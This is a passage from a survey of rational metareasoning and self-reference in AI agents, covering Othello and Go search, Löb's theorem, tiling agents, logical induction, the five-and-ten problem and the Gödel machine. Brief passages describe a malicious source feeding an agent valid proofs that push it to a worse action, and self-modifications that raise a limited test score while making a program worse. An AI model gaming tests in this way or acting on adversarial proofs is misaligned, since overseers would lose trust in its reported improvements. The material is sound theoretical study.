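In the other 80% of cases the agent still chooses A, so they add nothing to the sum. A calculation has value only if it might change the choice. Thinking more about A could also be worthwhile if it might lower the estimate of A below that of B. But a calculation that can only raise the estimate of A is a waste of time, however much the agent would learn from it.

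When the new estimate of B can take many values, one adds up the improvements over all the values above 10, each weighted by its probability. If *p(x)* is the probability density of the new estimate, the expected improvement is

`∫ p(x) (x − 10) dx`, taken from 10 upward.

This deals with much of the puzzle about foreseeing one's own conclusions. The agent only needs to know how likely each possible conclusion about B is, and it can estimate this from how similar calculations have turned out. An agent that wants to open the safe could use these estimates to compare factoring the number with asking the owner, without first finding the factors.

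However, probability theory has its own form of logical omniscience. If a deterministic program with fixed inputs returns 14, that result follows logically from the program and the inputs. The usual axioms assign a probability of 1 to whatever is logically certain, so a perfectly consistent agent would not assign this result a probability of 0.2. Metareasoning has to use what Good called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone.

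*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of the book, lists two further assumptions, that the agent knows what its outward actions will lead to and that it doesn't know how good the results will be. This fits board games well, since a player knows exactly what the board will look like after a move but has to calculate whether the new position is good.

### Playing Othello

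A board-game program usually explores a tree of possible moves and replies, and estimates the value of the position at the end of each branch. The standard method, alpha-beta search, explores the tree to a fixed depth but skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each extension of the tree as a decision. Their program, MGSS*, repeatedly makes the extension with the highest expected net value. When no extension has a positive expected net value, it plays the move that looks best. In Othello, it clearly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same formula for estimating positions, although it examined far fewer positions.

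The program can rule out many extensions without estimating any probabilities. Suppose its best move so far is worth 10, and the opponent has a reply to another move that leaves the program with 7. Studying the opponent's other replies cannot raise the value of that move above 7, because the opponent can still choose the first reply. The program could raise its estimate of the move only by examining that first reply further.

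MGSS* generated all the replies to a position at once. Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper first presented in 1990, described a successor, MGSS2, which generates them one at a time and can stop after a few. Russell tested it against alpha-beta search to two different depths:

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Games won by MGSS2 | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
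|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one-sixtieth as many positions as alpha-beta. Russell called the results preliminary. The score of 6 to 2 is weak evidence that MGSS2 plays better, since a player will win at least six of eight games against an equally good opponent about one time in seven. It is better evidence that MGSS2 can play about as well as alpha-beta while examining far fewer positions. But the table doesn't include the time MGSS2 spends deciding which positions to examine. To keep this time short, Russell calculated many of the required values in advance and approximated others. The probabilities came from statistics about Othello positions.

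MGSS2 estimates whether extending the tree is worthwhile, but it doesn't check whether the estimate itself is worth making. It applies the same formulas every time, so the agent chooses only which calculations to make about the game.

### Looking further than one step

Russell and Wefald's programs evaluated each calculation as if it were the last one before the move. Their 1989 paper shows that this assumption does not hold in general, because an agent may need several calculations to change its mind.

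For example, suppose A is again worth 10 and the agent currently estimates B at 7. The agent can make two calculations about B. Each reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2 and is equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by 2.5. One calculation can raise the estimate to at most 9.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead sees no benefit and chooses A. The agent does better if it makes the first calculation, and makes the second only if the first raises the estimate. The estimate then has a 1/4 chance of reaching 12, which is 2 more than A, so the expected improvement is 0.5. The agent makes 1.5 calculations on average, which reduce its payoff by 0.3, so its net gain is 0.2.

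Hay and colleagues described metareasoning as a sequential decision problem. The state is the list of results the agent has calculated so far. In each state, the agent can either make another calculation, which subtracts a fixed amount from its total reward, or stop and receive the expected value of the option that now looks best. An optimal policy is a rule for making this choice that gives the highest expected total.

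They proved that whenever the one-step rule calls for another calculation, so does the optimal policy, which means the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. They also proved that the average number of calculations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each calculation. If knowing everything about the options would improve the choice by 0.5 on average and each calculation loses 0.01, the agent should make at most 50 calculations on average.

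In a single case it may make many more. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option to find out which. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue until it has seen two more successes than failures, or the reverse. Successes and failures can keep cancelling out, so there is no fixed limit on how long this takes, although long runs are very improbable. The agent may end up using more computation than the decision was worth. It was still right to continue at each point, because the agent could not recover the computation it had already used.

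For some problems, there is a firm limit on how many simulations the agent should make. If it compares an option of known value with one whose success rate could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, it should make at most 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations, where a success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each simulation subtracts *c*. When *c* is 0.001, the limit is 247. The time needed to compute the optimal policy grows with 1/*c*², so planning the simulations takes longer when *c* is smaller. Hay and colleagues recommended computing this policy only if *c* is relatively large or the decision is critical.

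They also found that the usefulness of a calculation about one option can depend on the values of the others. In their example, the first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second 0.25 or 1.75. Finding out either value reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option. If it is 0, the agent should examine the first option. If it is 1, the agent should examine the second, because it would choose the third instead if the second turned out to be worth only 0.25.

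The theory also explains a weakness in UCT, a widely used method that had been very successful in the game of Go. Go programs simulate many games from each possible move to see which move does best. UCT distributes these simulations using a rule designed for gambling on slot machines, where each try costs or earns real money. A simulated loss does no more harm than a simulated win, so the rule is too reluctant to examine moves that look bad. The rule also doesn't specify when to stop, because it assumes that the gambler plays forever.

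Hay and colleagues changed the Go program Pachi so that it used the value of information to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate. It still used UCT for positions further ahead. On a small 9-by-9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the new version won 64% of its games against the old one. Part of this advantage came from stopping early when the best move was clear and saving the simulations for later moves. The improvement was largest with a medium number of simulations.

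### When choosing costs more than thinking

Finding the optimal policy for choosing inferences can be harder than the original problem. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved this kind of result for three simple forms of metareasoning.

One of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples is a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. It knows exactly how much money it would save by spending a given amount of time on each city. With five hours, it can save 2.5 by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. The extra hour changes the whole schedule, so the company can't build a good schedule by adding one hour at a time to wherever it helps most. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which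 probably means no method solves it quickly in all cases. The problem becomes easy if each additional hour spent on a city saves less than the previous one, but they point out that algorithms often need time to set up before they produce any improvement.

In another example, the results of thinking are uncertain. A robot can dig for gold at site A, silver at site B or copper at site C, or not dig at all.

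| Option | Chance of success | Value if successful | Time needed for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig for gold at A | 1/8 | 5 | 2 |
| Dig for silver at B | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dig for copper at C | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not dig | certain | 1 | none |

The tests for silver and copper are always right, and the test for gold is right 14 times in 15. The robot has five units of time, and its best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, it should then test for gold, because copper is worth less than silver and finding it would not change the robot's choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper, because that raises the expected value by 0.5, while testing for gold would raise it by about 0.41.

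With three sites, one can work this out by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that just deciding which option to examine first is NP-hard in general, even if each option allows only one test with two possible results. They treat tests and calculations alike, so the result covers thinking as well as gathering information. When an agent must choose among tests to find out the state of the world, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still.

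These results concern the worst case and the best possible policy, so they don't rule out useful approximations. According to *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024), most recent studies have used greedy or approximate methods, or have kept to problems with few states. But an agent that tried to choose its calculations optimally could easily spend more time choosing them than doing them.

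Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, responded by evaluating the whole program instead of each calculation. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in its environment. The best program for crossing a road may estimate the value of some calculations, or it may simply look both ways and go. Either way, the agent doesn't have to justify each step by further reasoning, because the designer chose the program beforehand. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses a related response to the regress, the "way of indirection", on which behaviour is rational if it results from rational deliberation.

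The designer still has to find the program. *Learning to select computations* (2017) proposes that the agent learn from experience which calculations are worth doing. The agent does this learning before it needs the result, so learning can be slow as long as the resulting rule is fast to apply.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. A language model can write out steps of reasoning before it answers, and each step takes computing time. They trained models with a reward that rises if the reasoning makes the correct answer more probable and falls as the reasoning gets longer. The trained models wrote 20 to 37% less text than models using two standard methods, and did about as well on the tasks. Such training gives a model a tendency to reason more about some questions than others, so it doesn't first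 have to infer that a question deserves more thought.

### Deciding how to decide

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to…* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman considered a person who can't tell which option is best and has to choose a method for finding out. The person may be equally unsure which method is best, how to choose a method, and so on. Lipman kept this whole hierarchy of choices without having the person work through it level by level. He gave conditions under which the hierarchy has a limit, a single decision problem that already includes the choice of how to solve it. Going up another level then adds nothing, and one can describe the person as choosing the best of the options as they perceive them.

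Lipman's argument drops the assumption that each choice comes before the next in time. It answers the objection that describing a limited reasoner as choosing optimally leads to a regress. It is less useful for writing a program, because a program has to carry out its steps in some order and the limit doesn't specify where to start.

### What OSCAR starts with

The philosopher John Pollock argued in *OSCAR* that an agent has to start from inferences that its designer or evolution built in. OSCAR is his design for an intelligent agent, implemented in LISP. By default, the agent believes that things are as they look, and that most things stay as they were a moment ago. It can also generalize from cases, and infer that something is probably a B if it is an A and most A's are B's.

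The agent can't learn these rules from experience, because it needs them to learn anything. To find out how often its vision is wrong, for example, it has to look at things, remember what it saw and generalize. It can then use what it learns to justify new kinds of inference, but only with the help of the built-in ones. Pollock therefore rejects the assumption that the agent chooses every inference, and argues that no agent could.

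Built-in rules are sometimes wrong, so their conclusions are defeasible, meaning that the agent withdraws them if it finds a good enough objection. Pollock distinguishes two kinds of objection. Suppose the litmus paper looks red. If a reliable colleague says it is blue, the agent has a reason for the opposite conclusion. If the agent learns instead that the lamp above the table is red, it can no longer rely on how the paper looks, though it has no reason to think the paper is blue. If it then finds out that the lamp is actually white, this second objection fails, and the agent can again believe the paper is red.

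An agent that reasons like this, such as OSCAR, can stop at any time and act on the conclusions that have survived so far, without having to prove that it has reasoned enough. It may later have to retract some of them. A deductive agent has to complete a proof before it can act on the conclusion, but it can then ignore objections.

The agent also needs to avoid drawing irrelevant conclusions. In a related paper, *Planning Agents*, Pollock argued that questions that arise during planning should direct the agent's reasoning. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, which the agent normally has no reason to infer. But if the cat is sitting on a board that will collapse under a little more weight, a plan to feed it has to account for the weight gain. In STRIPS, the programmer decides in advance which effects of feeding to include. Pollock objected that the programmer generally can't do this without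 first solving the planning problem. OSCAR is supposed to look for the relevant effects while it plans.

It also treats plans defeasibly. The agent can adopt a plan because it has reason to think the plan will work, then look for ways the plan might fail and repair it. The plan can also leave details open. For example, a person can plan to fly to Los Angeles before knowing when the flights leave, and work out the rest after looking at a timetable. For tasks that leave no time for explicit reasoning, Pollock allowed for "quick and inflexible" modules, which work only in suitable surroundings.

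Pollock's account explains how reasoning can begin and why an agent may act before finishing it. It gives less guidance on how long the agent should look for objections to a plan. An agent about to feed the cat will consider the possible effects of the extra weight only if something has already drawn its attention to the board.

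## Agents that reason about their own proofs and choices

Suppose an agent plans to prove which number opens a safe and then dial that number. It needs the premise that whatever it proves about the combination will be true. It can prove such a premise for a particular procedure, such as long multiplication. But if it will use its whole theorem prover, the premise must cover everything its theory can prove about the combination, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that a consistent theory cannot prove such a premise.

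### Löb's theorem

Let *T* be the theory in which the agent reasons, and let `□P` mean "*T* proves P". If *T* includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, `□P` is itself a sentence of *T*. Löb proved in 1955 that

if *T* proves `□P → P`, then *T* proves `P`.

*T* can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway.

The derivation uses three facts about proofs. If *T* proves P, it also proves `□P`. *T* proves that if "P → Q" and P are both provable, so is Q. And *T* proves `□P → □□P`. By the diagonal lemma, there is also a sentence L that is true if and only if L's being provable implies P. Now suppose that *T* proves `□P → P`:

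| Step | *T* proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `L ↔ (□L → P)` | The diagonal lemma |
| 2 | `□L → (□□L → □P)` | Step 1 and the first two facts |
| 3 | `□L → □□L` | The third fact |
| 4 | `□L → □P` | Steps 2 and 3 |
| 5 | `□L → P` | Step 4 and the supposition |
| 6 | `L` | Steps 1 and 5 |
| 7 | `□L` | Step 6 and the first fact |
| 8 | `P` | Steps 5 and 7 |

If P is the sentence "0 = 1", then `□P → P` amounts to "*T* is consistent". So if *T* proves its own consistency, it also proves that 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which was an obstacle when McCarthy's robot tried to prove that it did not know a telephone number.

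The three facts resemble the assumptions behind the paradoxes about knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the resulting inconsistency.

### An agent that cannot approve its own successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares gave a simpler version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a program called the suggester that looks for a better action. The agent takes a suggested action only if the suggester supplies a proof in *T* that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

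The agent's designers can easily justify this arrangement. The agent takes either the fallback action or an action that *T* proves to be at least as good. If everything *T* proves is true, the agent never does worse than the fallback.

Suppose the suggested action is to build a successor with the same design, and the agent tries to repeat its designers' argument. By inspecting the successor's program, it can prove that the successor will take either its fallback action or an action that *T* proves to be at least as good. To conclude that the action is at least as good, the agent needs *T* to prove `□P → P` for every sentence P of the form "action *a* is at least as good as the fallback". But if *T* proved all of these, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every action, however bad, is at least as good as the fallback.

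The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this argument, although the successor is as safe as the agent itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. The designers avoid it because they believe *T*'s theorems are true, which *T* cannot prove. Fallenstein and Soares count leaving one's program unchanged as one way of choosing a successor, so even an agent that only plans to go on thinking faces the obstacle.

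*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions whether such agents matter. To prove anything about its environment, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. The book argues that these priors are arbitrary, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares conceded that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defended it as a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code. They also argued that the underlying problem is not limited to formal proofs.

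In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have found a good argument that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons like this at every step and never presses the button.

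Each step of the agent's reasoning is plausible if the agent may trust its own later arguments. When *T* is ordinary set theory, the agent can't prove that this trust is justified, so it takes the fallback action of pressing the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so the theorem still matters when proofs are limited in length. He used this version to get programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In a simpler case without these limits, each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that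 both cooperate, then both do, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so they cooperate.

### Weaker and stronger theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered letting the successor use a weaker theory. *T0* is the usual axioms of set theory, and each later theory adds to the one before it the principle that everything the earlier theory proves is true. An agent that uses *T7* can then approve a successor that uses *T6*, which can approve one that uses *T5*. A successor that uses *T0* can't approve another in this way.

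This is enough for a plan with a known number of stages of reasoning, since the agent can start with a strong enough theory. An agent that must run indefinitely will eventually run out of theories. Fallenstein therefore constructed an infinite sequence in which the numbers go up instead of down. An agent that uses *Tn* can prove that a successor using *Tn+1* will be right about certain statements, those of the form "for every ℓ, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. "The AI does not destroy the world in the first ℓ steps" could be one such case. Fallenstein and Soares showed that the comparison with the fallback also has this form if the agent discounts later rewards suitably. "Someone will press the button at some time" does not have this form, so the construction does not justify the argument for waiting.

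*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) stresses that approving a particular judgement is easier than approving every judgement another agent might make. For a self-modifying machine, the paper's approach could mean restricting which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite. A machine that could not rewrite its theorem prover could still change how it searches for plans.

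### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent might plan to act on conclusions it will reach later, even if it considers them only probably true. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried to make this precise in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their agent assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities.

Self-reference leads to a contradiction here too. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is less than 1", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If its probability for G is less than 1, it is certain of this and therefore certain of G, which makes the probability 1. If the probability is 1, it is certain of that and therefore certain that G is false. Christiano and colleagues avoided the contradiction by letting the agent know its probabilities to within any margin, however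 small, but not exactly. Its probability for G can then be 1. The agent is certain that this probability is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but mistakenly believes it is slightly below 1.

This small error does not prevent procrastination. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the system faces almost the same button paradox as proof-based systems. It also could not run on any computer.

Logical induction is a computable method for assigning probabilities to sentences before one can prove or disprove them. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarize the method, which they had presented in full in *Logical Induction* (2016). It works like a market:

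- Each day, the reasoner sets prices for sentences. A price of 50 cents means that it considers the sentence 50% probable. Roughly, a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- A theorem prover runs in the background and keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.
- Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices.

The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one can build a logical inductor for any such theorem prover.

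Some digits of π are too far along to compute in time. If the reasoner kept a price of 30 cents on each claim that one of these digits is a seven, a trader could profit by selling shares in all the claims, since only about a tenth are true. To avoid such losses, a logical inductor learns to give each claim a probability of about 10% long before the theorem prover settles it, provided there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

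The same method yields a kind of trust in one's own later thinking. Let `Pn(φ)` be the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ on day *n*, and let *f(n)* be a later day. The self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction* states roughly that

`Pn(φn | Pf(n)(φn) > p) ≳ p`

where the bar means "supposing that" and ≳ means "is at least, up to an error that vanishes as *n* grows". If the agent supposes that it will be more than 90% sure of φ after thinking until day *f(n)*, then on that supposition it is already at least about 90% sure of φ. It can therefore plan to think about φ and act on the result, without having proved that its conclusions will be true.

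The theorem is compatible with Löb's theorem because the trust is less than certain. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that if the background theory does not prove a sentence, the logical inductor's probability for that sentence does not approach 1. A consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency, so the inductor never becomes certain that the theory is consistent.

The self-trust theorem is also weaker than the formula may suggest. It applies to an infinite sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... that a computer can generate efficiently, and it describes what happens as *n* goes to infinity. It guarantees nothing about how much the agent trusts itself today when dealing with one particular safe.

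The trust is often deserved, since a logical inductor is well calibrated in a similar sense. If it keeps giving some sentences a probability near 80%, and the share of them that are true converges, it will converge to about 80%. But the share may not converge. *Logical Induction* describes sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in a block are all true or all false, depending on a digit of π that is too hard to compute. The right probability for each sentence is 50%, but on most days, far more or far fewer than half of the sentences so far will have been true.

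A logical inductor does not decide what to think about. The theorem prover works through proofs regardless of what the agent needs to know, so an agent would need another procedure to choose which φ to think about and for how long. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that how their reasoner updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked when an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which selects the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that changes its own later choices.

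The main result of Demski and colleagues does not require the agent to know what it will choose later, only that it will use its present rule to choose, much as a person can know that multiplying will reveal a product without knowing the product. But the agent must also either know how good its later choice will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider the assumption rather strong. They also restrict each self-modification to changing the agent's response to a single observation.

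*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the assumption that the agent knows how good the choice will be. If the agent misjudges this, self-modification can look better by at most the size of the error. The agent can come to trust itself fully only if this error shrinks to zero as it learns.

Demski and colleagues say that logical induction does not solve this problem either, because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that asks what it would have wanted to commit to at the start may therefore get an arbitrary answer.

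### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also go wrong by proving things about the choice it is making now. Suppose it may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and that it knows its own program. Let *A* be the amount it takes and *U* the amount it ends up with. The program looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

`(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)`

and takes the 5 if *x* is larger than *y*, or the 10 if *y* is larger. This seems sensible, since the sentence tells the agent what it will get in each case. Now let S be the sentence

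`(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)`

The second half looks false, but the agent may be able to prove S. The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

| Step | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `A = 5 → U = 5` | The agent gets what it takes |
| 2 | `A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0)` | If it takes 5, then "A = 10" is false, and an "if … then" sentence with a false condition is true |
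| 3 | `□S → A = 5` | If the agent can prove S, its program takes the 5 |
| 4 | `□S → S` | Steps 1 to 3 |
| 5 | `S` | Löb's theorem |

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. It has not proved anything false, because taking the 5 means it never takes the 10, which makes "if I take 10, I get 0" true.

Step 3 depends on the order in which the agent finds proofs. The sentence "if I take 5 I get 5, and if I take 10 I get 10" has a much shorter proof. An agent that finds this proof first and acts on it will take the 10. S is then false, so a theory that proves only truths does not prove it. Step 3 fails for this agent because it acts only on the first proof it finds. The argument works against an agent that looks for a proof of S before it considers any other sentence.

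An agent may also be misled when someone else chooses the proofs. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, another forum post, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof validly shows to be best. A malicious source can then supply a valid proof that leads the agent to take the worse action. McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program, which also acts on other people's proofs, would also be vulnerable if it compared its options using sentences like S.

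*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* reduces the five-and-ten problem to a simpler one, in which an agent chooses between coffee, worth 1, and death, worth −100. The agent follows the rule "if I can prove that I will choose death, I choose death, and otherwise I choose coffee". A proof that it will choose death therefore makes it do so, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The rule is obviously bad, because proving that one will do something is no reason to do it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem follows a similar rule, although nobody wrote it down.

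One might therefore have the agent defy such proofs by taking any action it proves it won't take. A consistent agent then never proves that it won't take the 10, and the argument for S fails. But *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that both approaches have pitfalls. An agent that accepts proofs about its own actions is vulnerable to proofs like that of S, while one that defies them runs into the troll bridge problem.

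In a common version of this problem, an agent would like to cross a bridge watched by a troll. The troll will blow up the bridge only if the agent crosses despite a proof that it would not. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it then crossed, it would do so despite a proof that it would not, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it does not cross, even though it could have crossed safely for an ordinary reason.

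### Leaving the decision out

McCarthy and Hayes had described another repair in 1969, decades before anyone discussed the five-and-ten problem in these terms. They wanted to explain how a deterministic machine can consider several actions when it will perform only one. They pictured the world as a system of automata, simple machines that change state at each tick of a clock and send each other signals. To find out what an automaton can do, they proposed disconnecting its outgoing signals and replacing them with inputs that can be set freely. The automaton *can* bring about a condition if some sequence of these inputs would bring it about.

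The example has three automata, all starting in state 0. At each tick, the second automaton adds the first one's signal and twice the third one's signal to its state.

| Automaton | Signals it actually sends | Can it put the second automaton in state 1? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, then 1 at each later tick | Yes, by sending 1 at the first tick |
| Third | Always 0 | No, because the first automaton's 2 has already taken the state past 1 |

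The second automaton therefore goes through states 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1, although the first automaton could have put it there.

In the bills problem, the method disconnects the agent's output from its program and sets the output to 10, which yields 10 dollars. A proof that the program will take the 5 therefore has no bearing on what happens if the output is 10. "If I take 10, I get 0" is false in the disconnected system, and the proof of S fails. McCarthy and Hayes thought this was roughly the right notion of "can" for a program that decides by reasoning, because such a program has not yet computed what it will do.

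The situation calculus already includes the same repair, because an axiom can state that the agent has ten dollars in the situation `result(take(10), s)`, whether or not it will take the 10. Green's theorem prover compared such situations and had no axioms about which action its own program would choose, so it could not have derived S.

What a person can do depends on where we make the cut. If the cut is at the joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If the cut is at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the person can no longer do this but can still ride a unicycle without having learned how. McCarthy and Hayes also imagined an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which contains the person's knowledge. If the cut is there, the person cannot dial the President's secret number without knowing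 it.

The answers also depend on how one divides up the world. McCarthy and Hayes imagined a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one automaton and all the bodies as another. They argued that the usual division into people and things is objectively better because a head interacts much more closely with its own body than with other heads. They used a counting argument to conclude that a system is very unlikely to have two quite different divisions that both work this well.

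This helps less if the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose a copy in the next room faces the same choice, and both get a large bonus if they both take the 5. If we cut only the first agent's output, its choice can vary while the copy's stays fixed, even though the two programs always do the same thing. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant treat as an open problem how, in general, an agent that is part of the world it reasons about can work out what would follow from an action it does not take.

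The cut causes a more direct problem for an agent that wants to plan its own reasoning, because it leaves out the process that the agent wants to plan, the one that leads to its decision. Suppose the agent considers factoring 8051 and then dialling the larger factor to open a safe. If its dialling movements are free inputs, factoring appears unnecessary, because some sequence of movements would dial 97 and open the safe at once.

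A cut further inside the agent avoids this mistake. The agent can treat "start factoring" as a free output of its organ of will and the factoring routine as part of the world outside the cut. It can then predict that the routine will find 97 and pass it to the part that dials. Haas's robot treated its `prove` instruction this way. But the agent can't plan the inferences by which it decides to start factoring, because they happen inside the cut. If it moves the cut further inward so that some of those inferences fall outside, it still can't plan whatever process makes the remaining choice.

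### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a problem solver that starts with axioms about its hardware, its goals and its entire initial code, including the part that searches for proofs. While the machine works on a problem, the proof searcher tries out programs that generate proofs. If it finds a proof that rewriting some of the machine's code would be useful, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can affect any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

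A rewrite counts as useful only if it is better than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The machine therefore also has to prove that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal, whereas a hill-climbing program can get stuck with a change that is better only than its neighbours.

The Gödel machine comes close to what McCarthy and Hayes wanted from their reasoning program, because it can prove that a change in its own thinking will be beneficial and then make the change. It avoids the regress of deliberation because its first proof searcher runs without a proof that the search is worthwhile. Until it finds a suitable proof, it keeps using its initial methods, even if they are poor.

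According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Löbian obstacle affects this machine in two ways. The machine can't prove that a new Gödel machine using the same theory will be reliable, for the same reason as before. It also has trouble proving that a rewrite is better than carrying on, because carrying on means continuing to act on proofs in *T*. If *T* were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. It can't prove that *T* is consistent, so it can't rule this out and can't prove that any rewrite would be strictly better. It could avoid the first difficulty by accepting only successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares considered this undesirable.

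In 2006, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that no practical implementations existed yet, and that building one would probably require choosing the initial axioms and proof searcher carefully.

A program could also accept changes on weaker grounds than proof, such as passing a set of tests. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that if an automatic check of this kind always finishes, it cannot both accept every improvement and reject everything else.

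In the proof by Moser and colleagues, the current program outputs 0, and a new program is an improvement if it outputs 1. One can write a new program, *q*, that runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The agent therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or misses one that is. The same holds for checks that make random choices with a limited rate of error, and for a search that only has to find one improvement among a list of proposals. They note that the basic result is close to Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs compute.

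A check can still be reliable if it is allowed to miss improvements. For example, a time-limited search for proofs in a theory that proves only truths would reject *q*, and *q* would then output 1. Moser and colleagues also show that if an agent has a fixed number of proposals and judges each by a test of limited length, it can try them all and find an improvement whenever there is one. But this guarantee covers only the score on the limited test. They construct a series of changes that each raise that score but make the program worse by the true measure.
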